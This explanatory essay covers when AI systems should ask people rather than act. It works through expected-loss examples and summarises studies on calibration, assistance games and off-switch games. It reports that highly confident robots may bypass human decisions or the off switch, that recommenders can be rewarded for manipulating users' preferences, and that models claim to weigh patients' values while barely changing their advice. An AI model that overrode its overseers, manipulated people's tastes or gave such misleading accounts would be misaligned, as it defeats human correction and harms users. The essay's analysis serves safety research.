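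*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts permission among the things an answer can change, so asking can be worthwhile even when the answer is unlikely to change the system's guess. A banking assistant may be 99% sure that a customer wants to pay a bill and still need to ask her permission, because the money is hers.

### When a mistake can't be undone

Irreversible harm makes $L$ larger. If a mistake costs 100 instead of 10, the system should ask at any confidence below 94%:

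| Confidence in the guess | Mistake costs 10 | Mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Acting 2, asking 1.5: ask | Acting 20, asking 6: ask |
| 90% | Acting 1, asking 1.5: act | Acting 10, asking 6: ask |
| 95% | Acting 0.5, asking 1.5: act | Acting 5, asking 6: act |

At 95% confidence, the system should act rather than ask a question whose answer is no more reliable than its guess, however terrible a mistake would be. High stakes can justify a better question, though. Suppose a long conversation counts as a loss of 3 and produces an answer that is right 99% of the time. If a mistake is a loss of 100, the expected loss is 4 with the conversation and 5 without it, so the conversation is worth having. If a mistake is a loss of 10, the expected loss is 3.1 with the conversation and 0.5 without it, so the system should act.

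These figures weight both kinds of mistake equally, though they are seldom equally bad. Suppose that failing to resuscitate a patient who wants it is a loss of 100, resuscitating one who doesn't is a loss of 10, and a system is 85% sure that this patient would refuse. The expected loss is 15 if doctors follow the system's guess and 8.5 if they resuscitate her. They should therefore resuscitate her even though she would probably refuse, unless the system is more than about 91% sure that she would. However, a patient who dreads lingering on a ventilator might consider unwanted resuscitation worse, so the system also has to infer how bad each mistake would be to the patient.

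Asking this patient beforehand would have led to a loss of only about 2.2, even allowing for wrong answers. It is now too late to ask the mother on the ventilator. A system that talks to people while they are well should therefore prioritise questions that nobody will be able to ask later.

For ordinary tasks, a system can often act without asking if it chooses a reversible action. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". The assistant would hardly need to ask before moving the files into a folder, since the user can move them back.

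This approach relies on people to correct mistakes, which they do inconsistently. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had language models draw up plans, such as delivery routes, for an operator who knew facts missing from the records. After a wrong plan, 43% of the replies from human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it. Even so, the share of unworkable plans fell from 32.9% initially to 7.6% after up to two revisions. A 7.6% failure rate may be acceptable for a delivery route that nobody has driven yet, but not for an injection.

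### Does a system know when it is unsure?

The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A system whose stated confidence is 95% but which is right only 80% of the time will act when it should ask. This adds an average loss of 0.5 units per decision if a mistake does 10 units of harm, and 14 units if a mistake does 100. A system whose stated confidence is 80% but which is right 95% of the time will ask needlessly, which adds a loss of 1 unit per decision in both cases. Overconfidence is therefore much worse than underconfidence when the harm is irreversible.

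Language models' stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to act or ask. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Those tests did not cover preferences, but GPT-4's stated confidence about patients' treatment choices also barely changed as it received more of their answers.

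Developers can instead use the probability a model assigns to its answer as it generates the text. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins answered survey questions for paid workers when this probability was above 75%, and left the rest to the workers. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and differed from the workers' own answers by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. This average doesn't show that the threshold worked, because the twins might have been about as accurate on the questions they left to the workers.

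*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the act-or-ask rule directly. A language model estimates the probability of each possible answer to a question, works out how much knowing the answer would improve its decision, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. One test mixed two guessing games, in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. The disease game used real conversations between doctors and patients.

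With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01. The best alternative scored 3.65, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives to each penalty. At the highest penalty, 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while a system that never asked scored zero. A system with accurate probabilities should do at least as well as one that never asks, so the method probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases, where the stakes were higher, than for animals.

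A system may also detect that a preference is uncertain but fail to act on that uncertainty. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, using eight models and invented conversations. In one conversation, a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring the local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her old preference is settled at first, then uncertain, then out of date.

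People who judged sample replies wanted the assistant to treat these cases differently. When the preference was settled, they chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose that kind of reply only 8.5% of the time, and mostly preferred one that asked, checked or offered alternatives. The models adapted much less:

| State of the preference | Acceptable reply when the model writes its own | Acceptable reply when the model picks from four |
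|---|---|---|
| Settled | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Out of date | 47.9% | 83.5% |

Dey and colleagues conclude that models recognise a suitable reply far more reliably than they produce one. The table exaggerates the gap, because two of the four options were always acceptable and a random pick would be right half the time. If the models guessed whenever they didn't recognise a suitable reply, they recognised one in about 65% of the uncertain cases, which is still 28 percentage points higher than their success rate when writing their own. The scoring was also strict, because a reply that mainly acted on the old preference failed even if it added a question. Language models did most of the judging, though they agreed well with human judges.

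Prompts that told the models when to ask mostly made them more cautious in every situation, even when the preference was settled. Training four smaller models with rewards for matching people's choices in each situation worked better, raising their average score from 48.0% to 65.5%. The best ordinary training reached 55.5%.

Systems that do ask often ask about the wrong things. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, an operator might know that one van had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan, and that another had to be back by 10:40, which didn't. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. Most of these facts concerned circumstances rather than preferences, but a system that can't tell which missing facts would change a delivery plan is unlikely to know which of a patient's unstated preferences would affect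 their treatment.

### Assistance games

The rule so far covers a single decision. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes an ongoing interaction in which a machine learns what a person wants as it acts. In this setup, now called an assistance game, the person and the machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each function the person might have. It gets more reward by learning which one is right, so it benefits from watching, asking and sometimes waiting.

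*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person if it helps and −10 if it harms, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it helps. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth zero. Letting the person decide is worth 6 if the person always judges the plan correctly, and 5 if they misjudge it 10% of the time. The robot therefore does best to let the person decide and to leave the off switch working, even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

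The robot's incentive to let the person decide depends on how uncertain it is. If it puts the chance of helping at 95%, going ahead is worth 9 and letting the same fallible person decide is worth 8.5, so it does better by ignoring them. This is the act-or-ask rule with no penalty for asking, under which a guess that is 95% likely to be right is better than an answer that is 90% likely to be right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less reason to let someone switch it off when it is very certain of what they want and knows that they are irrational.

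If the 95% is accurate, overruling the person does some good on average. But the figure may come from a wrong model of the person. A robot that assumes people choose what they want will become surer that a dieter wants cake with every cake the dieter eats, and behaviour alone can't reveal the error. The robot will then be most confident, and least inclined to defer, when it is badly wrong.

Whether an assistant should ask also depends on what it and its user can each see. If an assistant has evidence that an invoice is fraudulent and its user can't see that evidence, asking whether to pay may produce a worse decision than refusing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that giving the person better information can give the machine a reason to defer less.

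One reply to the wrong-model objection is that a machine should keep some doubt about its model, whatever it observes. Suppose it always allows a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and that a wrong model's guess is no better than a coin toss. Its confidence can then never exceed 90%. Under the act-or-ask rule with the earlier figures, it could still act when the loss from a mistake is 10, but would always ask when the loss is 100. One drawback is that it would keep asking about serious matters long after some people had made their wishes clear. Another is that someone has to choose the 20% figure.

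A different reply, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* attributes to Shah and colleagues (2020), is that assistance games are better than the usual approach, in which a system learns a reward function first and then pursues it. In an assistance game, the system does both at once, so it can keep asking and being taught while it works. This helps a system that lacks information, but not one that misinterprets the information it gets. Designers could also make the off switch unconditional, so that the person can use it whatever the machine calculates. The machine would then stop even when the person was mistaken, which seems acceptable if nobody can verify the machine's confidence.

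*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a more basic assumption in assistance games, that the person already has a reward function and the machine is only uncertain about which one it is. If people partly work out what they want when someone asks them, the machine may be trying to infer a preference that doesn't exist yet.

### What questions do to the people who answer them

Asking a question has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to reply. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Everyone received three prepared answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week and wanted to install it themselves might get a plan for installing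 it themselves after a two-week delivery.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste, presumably because the assistant's answers already suited them. But they also accepted more faulty answers. Their acceptance of correct answers rose by a similar amount, so they were about as good as the others at telling correct answers from faulty ones, but more willing to accept either. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

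The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the answers whose fault concerned one of those topics and 43% of those whose fault concerned something else. The questions had been about preferences, and the faults broke separate requirements, so asking how someone wanted to install a lock was no evidence that the lock would arrive in time.

If people accept 39% of faulty answers without questions and 52% with them, questions must reduce the number of faulty answers by roughly a quarter or more before fewer of them are accepted. Good questions may well do that for faults that come from misunderstanding what someone wants, but not for other kinds of error. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a personalised answer. Nobody actually had to rent the flat or use the lock, either, and people might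 check more carefully if they did.

### Knowing a preference and using it

Asking is pointless if the system then ignores the answer. In the first example, the system was 80% confident, and the expected loss was 2 from acting and 1.5 from asking. If the system used only half of the answers it received and otherwise acted on its guess, it would be right 87.5% of the time after asking. The expected loss from asking would then be 2.25, higher than the loss from acting.

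Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether four language models changed their medical advice when patients said what mattered to them. The models received two cases, one about cancer and one about the heart, with patient statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, and in the direction the values implied between 62.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

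The choice of model affected recommendations more than a typical patient's stated preferences did. With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so a hospital could change the advice its patients get by switching models.

A small shift isn't necessarily a fault, because chest pain may need investigating whatever the patient values, and a model whose rating starts at 2 can only go down by one point. The models also rated their own advice, and 104 trials on two cases are too few to rank them. But the study does show that when a model says it has considered a patient's values, this is no evidence of how much they affected its advice. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the values before reasoning didn't make it more responsive to them.

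In long conversations, a system may lose track of a preference and so fail to use it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Some users state a preference outright, and others reveal it gradually through remarks about their experiences. Much later, the user makes a request without repeating the preference. For example, a user who likes traditional inns asks only for a place to stay in Japan.

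GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed preferences significantly less well when users expressed them indirectly and when more unrelated conversation came in between. For some weaker models the trend wasn't significant, perhaps because they made little use of the preferences even in easy cases. Reminding a model to recall the user's preferences helped. In a small test in which users revealed their preferences gradually, a program that kept summaries of what it had learned scored 4.3 out of 5 for awareness of the preference, while one that retrieved old messages scored 3.7.

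A benchmark can also easily overstate what a system knows about someone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.3% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing any conversation, compared with 25% for random guessing. For a user who disliked gym routines, for instance, three options described routines, so the fourth stood out. On true-or-false questions, which did not let the model compare options, it scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

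### Systems that change what people want

All these calculations assume that the person's preferences don't change while the system learns them. The original definition of an assistance game explicitly treats the reward function as fixed. *The Specification Trap* points out that a reward function inferred from someone's behaviour may no longer apply once the system has changed their environment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) showed that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing them.

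Suppose a reader enjoys long reports at 5 points each and angry commentary at 3, but a month of nothing but commentary would change these values to 2 and 8. A system shows her one item a day, and its score is her average enjoyment per item in each month, added up over a year. If it always shows reports, it scores 60. If it always shows commentary, it scores 3 for the first month and 88 for the other eleven, or 91 in total, although by her original values the same year would score only 36. A system that maximises her enjoyment will therefore change her tastes, and if anyone asks her at the end of the year, she will say that it shows her what she likes.

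Calibration doesn't protect against this. The system's guess that she would choose commentary might be right 30% of the time in January and 90% in December, and a calibration test in December would show no problem.

Judging everything by a person's original preferences is also unsatisfactory. It would count against a music course that taught someone to love opera and a rehabilitation programme that helped a patient value a life she had once dreaded. People can sometimes say in advance which changes they would welcome, and the reader might agree to the opera but refuse the commentary. A system that asked her in January could at least record her answer and compare its later behaviour with it.
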